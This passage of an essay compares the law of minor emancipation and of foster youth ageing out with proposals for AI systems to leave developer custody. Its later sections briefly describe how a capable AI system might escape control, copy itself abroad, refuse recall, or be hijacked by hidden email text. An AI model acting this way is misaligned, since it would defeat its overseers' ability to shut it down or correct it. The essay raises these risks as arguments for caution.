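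Parents can reasonably object that they would have to pay for a child they no longer have the right to guide. They couldn't tell her to come home at night, choose a cheaper flat or stay in school, although all three affect how much money she needs. Similar arguments come up when courts order divorced parents to pay for an adult child's education. Critics of those orders think that support for adults should be voluntary and come with some control, and that it encourages young people to stay dependent.

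These arguments are much stronger for a twenty-year-old than for a sixteen-year-old girl. Her parents would have owed her support until majority if she had stayed, so an order to continue it creates no new burden. The law also separates payment from daily control in other cases, such as when a divorced father pays for a child who lives with her mother. And under Cataldo's proposal, the parents would have lost their authority because of their own conduct.

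The first of the proposal's two practical weaknesses is that parents may have little to give. Jhette's mother paid out of a retirement benefit that was her only income. An order provides only what the court can collect, and a minor who signed a lease relying on it could fall behind on rent by the second month.

The second concerns parents who would not otherwise have contested the emancipation. If a finding of abuse could cost a father several thousand dollars, he has good reason to hire a lawyer and dispute everything. In California he could also defeat the petition by refusing to accept that his daughter lives elsewhere. Adding only Cataldo's amendment to California's law might therefore leave some maltreated minors with neither emancipation nor support. Michigan avoids most of this because support continues without any finding of fault, and a parent who isn't paying can't block the petition.

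### Returning to minority

California and Michigan both let a court undo an emancipation, but for different reasons and at the request of different people. According to the California Globe, a California court may void a declaration that somebody obtained dishonestly, or rescind one because the minor has run out of money.

| | Voiding in California | Rescission in California | Rescission in Michigan |
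|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any person, or any public or private agency | The minor, the minor's conservator, or the county's district attorney | The minor or a parent |
| Grounds | Fraud, or withholding material information | The minor is indigent and has no means of support | The minor has no means of support, or minor and parent agree, or the family is living together again |

If an emancipated minor in California is penniless, their parents can't apply to rescind the declaration of emancipation themselves. This protects the minor from a parent who would use temporary hardship to regain control. Parents can ask the court to void the declaration, but only by showing that the minor lied or hid something important, for example by inventing a job.

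A minor in California may count as indigent if her only income is public assistance. The district attorney probably has a role because rescission lets a county that is supporting a minor ask her parents to pay instead, if they can. This makes welfare risky for the minor to rely on, since claiming benefits after losing her job may give grounds for ending her emancipation.

Whether that would help her depends on why she left. If she and her parents have made up, she gets a home and financial support. If her father beat her, she regains a legal right to his money but comes back under his legal authority. Returning to minority should at least let a juvenile court protect her again, so foster care might be the better outcome for her. But a frightened minor who doesn't know this could reasonably decide to sleep in a car and tell nobody.

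Rescission has a different purpose in Michigan, where parents still owe support to a minor emancipated by a court. It mainly restores the parents' control and the legal limits on what the minor can do. This helps explain Michigan's other two grounds for rescission. A seventeen-year-old who has moved back home may no longer want to be a legal adult, and the court can end her emancipation even if she isn't destitute.

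Because contracts survive either procedure in California, a minor with three months left on a lease at $900 a month may still owe $2,700 after she has moved home. Michigan Legal Help's guide to emancipation lists the grounds for rescission but doesn't explain what happens to contracts the minor has already made. Anyone thinking of applying in Michigan would benefit from finding out first, because those contracts could affect her finances more than the rescission does.

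In both states, a court takes up the case of an emancipated minor in trouble only after someone files a petition, and the minor has to get by until a judge hears it.

### Foster care ending at 18

Far more young people lose their support by leaving foster care than by court emancipation. When Human Rights Watch's *My So-Called Emancipation* appeared in 2010, about 20,000 a year aged out of care across the United States. In California, 4,653 did so in 2008. California law did not allow a court to end a case because of age alone, and judges could keep a young person in care until 21 if it was in her best interests. But 72 percent of those who aged out were 18, partly because federal funding stopped at that age.

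Human Rights Watch interviewed 63 people who had left care in California and become homeless. They had very little when they left:

- 57 had no source of income.
- 65 percent had not graduated from high school.
- 62 percent had no medical coverage, although the law entitled former foster youth to it until 21.
- 48 had no adult to turn to in a crisis, such as needing a lift to the doctor when very ill. Nine thought they might have someone, and six were sure they did.

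One young woman, Karen D., was still in her graduation dress when her social worker told her about a shelter bed that she could keep for four months. Another, Natalie R., was three weeks from leaving care, and nobody had arranged where she would live. She had tested at an eighth-grade level the year before. When the interviewer asked about her plan, she said that she and her social worker were "talking about college".

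Human Rights Watch interviewed only people who had become homeless after leaving care, so the interviews can't show how often this happens. For an estimate, it relied on other research suggesting that around 20 percent of care leavers became homeless, which would be 5,300 of the 26,500 young people who left care in California from 2003 to 2008. California's Department of Social Services put the share who lacked safe and affordable housing when they left at 65 percent. Both figures can be right, because many people with no home of their own spend the first months on a friend's sofa.

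Many of those interviewed had also had no chance to practise living alone. Anya F. had to attend a class on everyday skills, but her group home wouldn't let her learn to take the bus by herself. Roberta E. went to a single class, a week before she left care, where staff showed her how to write a cheque, gave her some pots and pans and a certificate, and served pizza. Zane Miller's would-be petitioners are in a similar position, because they must prove an independence that nobody lets them build. The foster children, however, had to leave whether or not they could prove it.

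California's main subsidised housing programme for care leavers grew from 50 places in 2003 to 1,234 in 2008, but that was still about one place for every four people who left care that year.

### How far the comparison goes

Research on "emancipated" youth may not be about minors who went to court, because child-welfare agencies also use the word. *Emancipated foster youth's experiences and perceptions of the transition to adulthood* (Tyrell and Yates, 2018), for example, studies young people from foster care.

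Court-emancipated minors should be better off financially at the start. A California judge is supposed to have checked that they have a source of income, which 57 of the 63 lacked. They have also asked to leave, while most foster youth leave because they have turned 18. But they are younger, limits on minors' work may still apply to them, and they may have to show a court order to rent a flat, unlike foster youth who age out at 18. Both groups include many people whose parents mistreated them, so some of the hardship in each probably began long before the support stopped. Applying one group's homelessness rate to the other would be a guess.

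The finding about reliable adults probably does carry over, because it has little to do with age or legal status. The minors in Sanger and Willemsen's study were lonely too. A declaration of income and expenses doesn't show whether a petitioner has anyone to call, but a judge could ask her who would drive her to the hospital.

Since those interviews, foster care law has moved towards a slower exit. Congress had already voted in 2008 to offer states federal money for care up to 21, and California now lets eligible young people stay until then. Comparing those who stay with those who leave at 18 is an unreliable way to measure the benefit, because the two groups differ from the start. California used to let people stay past 18 mainly if they were on course to finish school by 19. Suppose that 80 percent of those on course would graduate wherever they lived, and only 20 percent of the others.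 The people who stayed would then graduate at four times the rate of those who left, even if the extra year had no effect.

Broader eligibility doesn't remove the selection bias, which could now make staying in care look either better or worse than it is. Some people leave at 18 because they have a job and a relative to live with, others because they are sick of social workers. A fairer test would compare similar young people in places that extended care at different times, so that whether they could stay depended on the law.

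Even without that test, extended care is relevant to emancipation because the people in it are legal adults. They can sign contracts and consent to their own medical treatment while the state still helps to house them. Human Rights Watch also wanted those who left at 18 to be able to return if they needed to. A nineteen-year-old who returned under that rule would still be an adult, whereas an emancipated sixteen-year-old in California who needs her parents' support again has to ask a judge to make her a minor again.

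## Emancipation as a model for AI systems leaving developer custody

The law treats AI systems as products or property, so they have no legal minority to leave. Their developers decide where they run, what training and resources they get, and what they may do. This section calls that control "developer custody". A few writers have compared it with parental authority, and the comparison matters more as the systems do more on their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes current AI as more autonomous and less predictable than ever, with some systems able to plan and act with little or no human oversight.

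### Owners as parents

Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggested five models that courts might use for AI systems: children, corporations, animals, employees and prisoners. Scherer offered the child model to anyone who "really want[s] to anthropomorphize" AI. Under it, a new system would have very limited rights and would gain more as it "matured", provided it behaved well. Its owner would be liable, as a parent might be, for harm it caused while in the owner's care. Under the prisoner model, a system would instead start with a human being's full civil rights and lose some if it broke the law.

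This is a sketch, without a test of maturity or anyone to apply one. It resembles the domain-by-domain approach more than emancipation, because the system would gain rights gradually while the owner stayed responsible. It may also be harder on owners than American common law is on parents.

Taken literally, the comparison has strange implications. Parents who fail to feed and house a child are guilty of neglect, so a developer might owe its system electricity and computing time. A company that put a model to work in its first week might be using child labour. These duties exist because children suffer without them, and nobody knows whether any AI system would.

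*AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, more usefully compares treating AI systems like minors with treating them like corporations. AI systems treated like minors might get protection from harm and some benefits, but they could not make contracts or go to court on their own. Those treated like corporations would have few protections but a general power to contract and sue. A business that wants its software to order supplies would want it to have a corporation's powers, while someone who fears that the software can suffer would want it to have a minor's protections.

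In California, an emancipated minor gains an adult's powers but gives up the right to parental support. An AI system has no such right to give up, so it would gain powers without losing anything, and the disadvantages would fall on the developer and the public.

A guardian could give an AI the protections without the powers. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, distinguish guardianship from ownership because a guardian must act for the ward's benefit, manage its affairs and deal with the legal system for it. But they note that an injured customer still cannot sue the AI itself, and that if the guardian disappears, the AI becomes an "orphan" with nobody responsible for it. They think such cases strengthen the argument for some default legal status.

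A developer would also make a poor guardian. If the system's interests required less work and the shareholders' interests required more, the company would owe conflicting duties. The same problem arises in family law when a parent lives on a child's earnings, and a court can appoint someone else to manage the money.

### Freedom from the start

Proposals to free AI systems are easier to find than procedures for doing it. In *Legal framework for the coexistence of humans and conscious AI* (2023), the Lithuanian law scholar Mindaugas Kiškis discusses "the inevitability of AI emancipation". He assumes that conscious, autonomous AI will eventually exist, and argues that the law should then recognise it as a free entity, separate from its creators or owners, with rights from the moment it emerges. These would include rights to exist, make its own decisions, own what it produces and have legal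 representation. It would also be responsible for harm it caused and could lose some of its freedom as a result.

Nothing in Kiškis's proposal resembles an emancipation petition. He doesn't say who would decide that a conscious system had emerged, what evidence they would need, or what the developer could say in reply. He does suggest guardians or representatives to act for the system, so he seems to expect it to need help with its new rights.

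His main practical argument is that people should grant freedom early, while AI has limited effects on the world and remains physically contained. They could then shape it "in the same way that humans nurture their own children". But parents do most of that shaping while they have custody. They choose a four-year-old's food, bedtime and school, and give up that control over the next fourteen years. If childhood is the model, it supports a long period of control followed by release.

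Other advocates of autonomy compare AI systems to children growing up. People let their children take on an adult's freedoms and become powerful, even if the children turn out to value things their parents dislike. These advocates argue that if an AI system had equally good mental capacities, it would be arbitrary to refuse it the same freedoms because it runs on silicon. This is a good argument against deciding by what a system is made of, but it doesn't establish that any system has those capacities. People are also comfortable releasing eighteen-year-olds partly because they have known a great many of them, and they lack that experience with AI systems. The argument's supporters generally accept that this difference is a reason to go slowly.

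A highly autonomous system has little reason to respect the law if the law offers it only a choice between being property and being deleted. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a review of a law professor's chapter on AI personhood, argues that a path to legal standing might encourage such systems to cooperate. A reader objects in a comment below the review that the models that want rights could also be the most dangerous ones to grant them to, if they are capable enough to escape control.

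That reply is a serious problem for any procedure modelled on emancipation, because the procedure begins with a request to leave. A judge can treat a sixteen-year-old's request as a sign of independence, but the same request from a capable AI system might be a warning sign.

The request may also be worth very little as evidence. Tomlinson and Torrance (2026) argue in *A Universal Declaration of AI Rights* that AI's digital nature calls for a legal framework separate from the one for humans. They asked several large language models what rights they should have, then had the models combine their proposals into a set they could all accept. But language models learn from human writing and from their developers' further training, so a developer could train one model to ask for its freedom and another to say that it is happy where it is. Parents who pressure a daughter into telling a judge that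 she wants to marry have less control than this, because they cannot rewrite what she wants.

### Separate rights, and who pays for harm

Most legal scholars who take AI personhood seriously treat it as divisible. Novelli and colleagues trace one version to Willick, who in the 1980s suggested a "partial personality" that would make an AI a person only for certain legal purposes. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) builds on *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, the German civil law concept of partial legal capacity. Under this approach, a system might be able to make a sales contract without having any right to vote, marry or continue existing.

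The powers would still depend on one another, as they do for minors. Hadfield and Koh, quoted in Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), point out that an AI agent that people could sue would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Without them, winning a case against it would be worthless.

Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, objects to the usual view behind most of these proposals, that an AI system should have more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous, aware or capable of acting on intentions. In her chapter "AI Personhood on a Sliding Scale", which the review discussed above quotes, she would instead give the most autonomous systems the narrowest set of rights and duties.

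Her reason is the developer's liability. Suppose one model gives a user instructions for shutting down the local power grid, and a more autonomous model shuts it down unprompted. If autonomy brings personhood, and personhood shields the developer, the company pays for the first blackout but not the second, so it would be better off releasing the more dangerous model. On the inverted scale, it would be liable for the second blackout and would have good reason to test that model thoroughly before release.

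Parents in Louisiana and Michigan once used emancipation paperwork to try to shed their own obligations. A company whose model keeps causing expensive accidents would have the same motive and more legal resources to act on it. An emancipation law for AI would therefore need to keep the developer liable after the system leaves its custody, at least for faults already present at that point.

Banteka's scale is less convincing once nobody controls the system. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* asks who pays if the developer is bankrupt, unknown, or another AI. It also objects that the scheme could never emancipate a system capable of joy and suffering, however long it behaved well. Both criticisms are fair, but they can be answered without giving up her main point. A legislature could protect a system from cruelty while refusing it the power to contract, as it does with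 a six-year-old.

### A company with an AI system in charge

Brensing, an independent researcher who runs a project on AI rights, has the most detailed plan for giving an AI system some freedom to act. Under the plan, which needs no new kind of legal person, an AI system would run the daily business of an operating company that could sign contracts, own assets and sell services. A holding company would own the operating company and act as its director. A human would control the holding company, which could veto decisions and shut the AI system down.

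The operating company's articles would bar it from working on weapons or violating human rights, and would require it to publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. Half its net profit would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of AI systems. The company would keep the other half to stay in business and expand what it can do.

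Some events would suspend the system's autonomy automatically, such as a breach of criminal law or a security failure that exposed customers' data. Others, such as a persistent failure to earn enough money, would start a review. That failure closely resembles California's ground for rescinding a minor's emancipation, but the holding company could take back control the same day, without petitioning a court.

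In this plan the company is the legal person, and the AI system remains a thing the company uses. The arrangement is less like emancipation than like a father letting his daughter manage the family shop. She may order stock and set prices, but he owns the business and can take back the keys. Brensing presents the arrangement as a foundation for cooperation rather than a way of keeping control. The veto and the shutdown power make that description hard to accept, although they also make the plan reasonably safe.

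Brensing's account of liability has a gap too. The holding company is supposed to bear ultimate legal liability, but Brensing also relies on courts to "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners responsible only when they have misused a company to avoid their obligations. Suppose the AI system causes €500,000 of damage and the operating company has €20,000. Under ordinary company law, the injured person gets €20,000 unless she can prove misuse. If the holding company had signed a guarantee, she could recover the other €480,000 from it without proving misuse, provided it had the money.

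A pilot using a Cypriot company is under development, so there are no results to judge yet.

Developers can also let a system do more without any company structure. A firm might allow its coding system to edit files, later allow it to change live servers, and withdraw the second permission after one bad deletion. This is useful practice in extending trust gradually, and most parents raise teenagers the same way. But a mother who lets her son stay out until midnight hasn't emancipated him, because she can change his curfew to ten o'clock tomorrow. Likewise, the system has no right to keep its permission, and nobody could go to court to restore it.

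### Objections to any legal personhood for AI

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced autonomous robots might receive "electronic personhood", mainly so that victims could be compensated when nobody else was clearly responsible. According to Novelli and colleagues, 156 experts from 14 countries signed an open letter against the idea. Critics such as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared that manufacturers would use the new legal persons to avoid liability. Novelli and colleagues add that corporate personhood helps people pool their money for a shared purpose, while an AI system usually has no such group behind it.

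An expert group appointed by the European Commission preferred to hold operators, users and manufacturers responsible, with compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. This is a strong answer to the argument from compensation, because an insurer can pay the hospital bill of a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot whether or not the robot is a legal person. European law has since continued to treat AI as a product.

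Insurance does not protect any interests an AI system might have of its own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that full legal personality based on an AI's inherent qualities is untenable for now. A machine would first have to demonstrably experience the world, feel obligation, and explain both what it is doing and why. The law has freed people in the past when it faced "undeniable moral evidence", but no such evidence yet exists for any AI system, and granting personhood without it would be sentimental.

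This is persuasive about full personhood today, but the standard may be impossible to meet. Nobody can demonstrate another being's experience directly, and those who profited from slavery denied the moral evidence about enslaved people for centuries. Brensing argues the opposite by comparing the consequences of each error. Wrongly granting status to a system that feels nothing wastes money and complicates the law, while wrongly refusing it to one that suffers could do grave and permanent harm. But a capable system wrongly granted status could also use its new legal powers against people. Brensing treats the danger from badly governed systems only as a reason to grant status, when it is also a reason to refuse it.

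Some US legislators have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. A Utah measure bars state officials from granting it in any form, and the review of Banteka's chapter describes a continuing legal battle over the measure. While the bar stands, the state's emancipation statute for sixteen-year-olds could hardly be extended to software.

Courts elsewhere are unlikely to act alone. Banteka also studied how American courts decide whether an artificial entity is a legal person. Novelli and colleagues report that the most common condition she found was a basis in statute, at 45 percent, followed by the right to sue and be sued, at 15 percent. The second condition is circular, because an entity normally has that right only if it is already a legal person. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to wait for legislation, or for AI systems to have played a recognised social role over a long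 period.

A basic limit of emancipation as a model is that a minor is already a legal person, so a judge who emancipates her never has to decide whether she is one. A court would have to decide that first for an AI system, and nothing in the law of emancipation would help it do so.

### No eighteenth birthday

Suppose a legislature made some AI systems legal persons and wanted a way for them to leave developer custody. The first difficulty would be that this custody has no natural end. A sixteen-year-old who loses her petition becomes an adult in two years anyway. Elizabeth Scott's defence of a general age of majority depends on this, because it means most minors lose little by waiting. An AI system whose petition failed might wait forever, or until its developer replaced it with a newer model and switched it off.

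So a mistaken refusal could harm an AI system far more than it harms a minor, if the system has anything to lose. That is a reason to review its status regularly, perhaps every two years, and to make the developer justify continued control each time, but not to release the system at an arbitrary age. Eighteen is a reasonable threshold for people because nearly all of them have finished school and can reason like adults by then, whereas a model has gone through no particular change eighteen months after its launch.

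### What a test of readiness would measure

People develop adult abilities unevenly, but within familiar limits. A judge who hears that a girl has paid her rent for two years can fairly assume that she also understands what a lease is and won't sign leases recklessly. An AI system's good performance on one task is much weaker evidence of how it will do on the next. It may write an excellent contract and then agree to an absurd one because of a sentence hidden in an email.

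Brensing lists eleven signs that a system has outgrown the status of a mere object, including pursuing goals independently, planning over long periods, modelling other actors, making its own tools and correcting its own mistakes. The list has the advantage that every sign can be observed without settling whether the system is conscious. But the signs mostly measure capability, and a program that ran a successful fraud for six months would show nearly all of them. Only one, responsiveness to ethical constraints and criticism, is much help in judging whether release would be safe.

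California's test has the same gap in principle, since it depends on a minor's money and living arrangements and not much on her honesty. The gap matters less for a minor because criminal law can still deter her. If she steals, the police can find her, and she has a strong interest in staying out of custody. It is unclear what would deter an AI system, or what it would mean to arrest one that runs on servers in three countries.

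A trial period would be better evidence than any list of abilities. Courts prefer a minor's record of paid bills to her promises. An AI system could build a similar record in a narrow job under supervision. Developers can avoid the trap that Zane Miller described for minors by handing over one task at a time. They still could not be sure that a system that behaves well under supervision will do so without it.

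### Copies and updates

A declaration of emancipation names one person, who will still be the same person when a lease they sign ends, but an AI model can run as many copies at once. Suppose a developer runs 500 copies of a model and a judge examines one of them for a week. The order might free that copy, all 500, or the underlying file from which the developer can start another thousand. If one copy then borrows $10,000, the lender will need to know which other copies are also liable for the debt.

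Updates cause a similar problem. The developer, or the system itself, might change the model a month after the hearing, and the judge's findings would then describe a model that no longer exists. A teenager also changes between 16 and 18, but no one can replace her character overnight. An order for an AI system would have to define what it covers and require a new assessment after any major change. Somebody would therefore have to keep monitoring the system, which is an odd condition to place on a release from custody.

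Registering a company solves the problem for the people who deal with the system. A supplier has a contract with the operating company, whichever copy or version is running it, and can sue the company if the bill isn't paid. This is probably the best reason to prefer a structure like Brensing's to emancipation. But registration protects only the supplier. If the holding company replaced the first AI system with a cheaper one, the contracts, money and good reputation would all pass to the replacement.

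### Computing costs and earnings

An AI system supporting itself would have to pay for computing hardware and electricity, much as an emancipated minor pays for rent and food. At an invented price of $3 an hour, hardware running all day would cost $2,160 over a 30-day month, so a system that earned $1,800 from its work would be $360 short. A minor with that shortfall may lose her flat, but the system could shut down with its files in storage and start again when somebody paid. Running out of money need not be a disaster for it, as long as the storage bill is paid.

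A court could order the developer to keep paying for the system's computing time, much as New Mexico's highest court let Jhette Diamond keep her right to support. But Jhette's mother had a duty to support her from birth, and a developer has no such duty unless a legislature creates one. If every new model came with a right to computing time, a company that produced thousands of them could face ruinous bills, and it would more likely stop making models that might qualify than pay them. A smaller duty, to store a retired system's files safely, would be much cheaper and would keep later choices open.

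An AI system that paid for its own computing would still not be independent, because whoever owned the hardware could switch it off. A system that left its developer would therefore usually come under the practical control of a data centre's owner. A tenant also depends on a landlord, but losing her lease does not stop her from thinking.

The developer also has a stronger claim to object than most parents do. A minor who leaves home takes little that belongs to her parents, but a departing model would take a file that its developer may have spent a fortune creating and that competitors would want to examine. Lawmakers who forced the release would have to decide whether the developer deserved compensation.

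The closest precedent for handling an AI system's earnings is the old common-law rule that a father received his child's wages in exchange for supporting the child. Developers similarly pay for the system and collect what it earns. Kiškis would give the system ownership of its products, which would end this exchange all at once. A more cautious version would let the developer recover its costs first, then put a share of later earnings into a fund for the system's computing and for claims against it.

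Because of this financial interest, a developer should not make the final decision on release. A developer with a profitable model would have far more reason to refuse than Jacqueline P.'s father, who was not living on her wages. It might agree too readily if the model were unprofitable or dangerous. An independent body would have to decide in either case, and it would need enough technical knowledge to question the developer's account.

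### Taking a release back

Rescinding a minor's emancipation works because there is only one of her. An AI system that controlled its own files could copy them to computers in other countries, and a judge who rescinded its release might recover one copy and miss the rest. Even if the system hadn't copied itself, it might have moved money or changed other software in ways that nobody could reverse.

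Brensing describes legal agency under the two-company plan as reversible, and it is, because the holding company keeps custody of the system and can always switch it off. A system that could really leave custody could also refuse to return, so a legislature would have to choose how much independence and how much reversibility it wanted. It hardly has to make this choice with minors, since a seventeen-year-old can live freely for a year and still be found and returned to custody.

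For this reason, partial emancipation is a more useful model than a single change of status. A system could have the power to contract while its files stay on hardware that somebody else controls, and a court could withdraw that power without having to locate the system. Louisiana's old rule, which limited debt to one year's income, would transfer well. It would cap each loan to an AI-run company with an annual income of $50,000 at that amount. The rule on total debt would need to be stricter, because software could sign thousands of bad loans in an hour, far more than a teenager might sign in a year.
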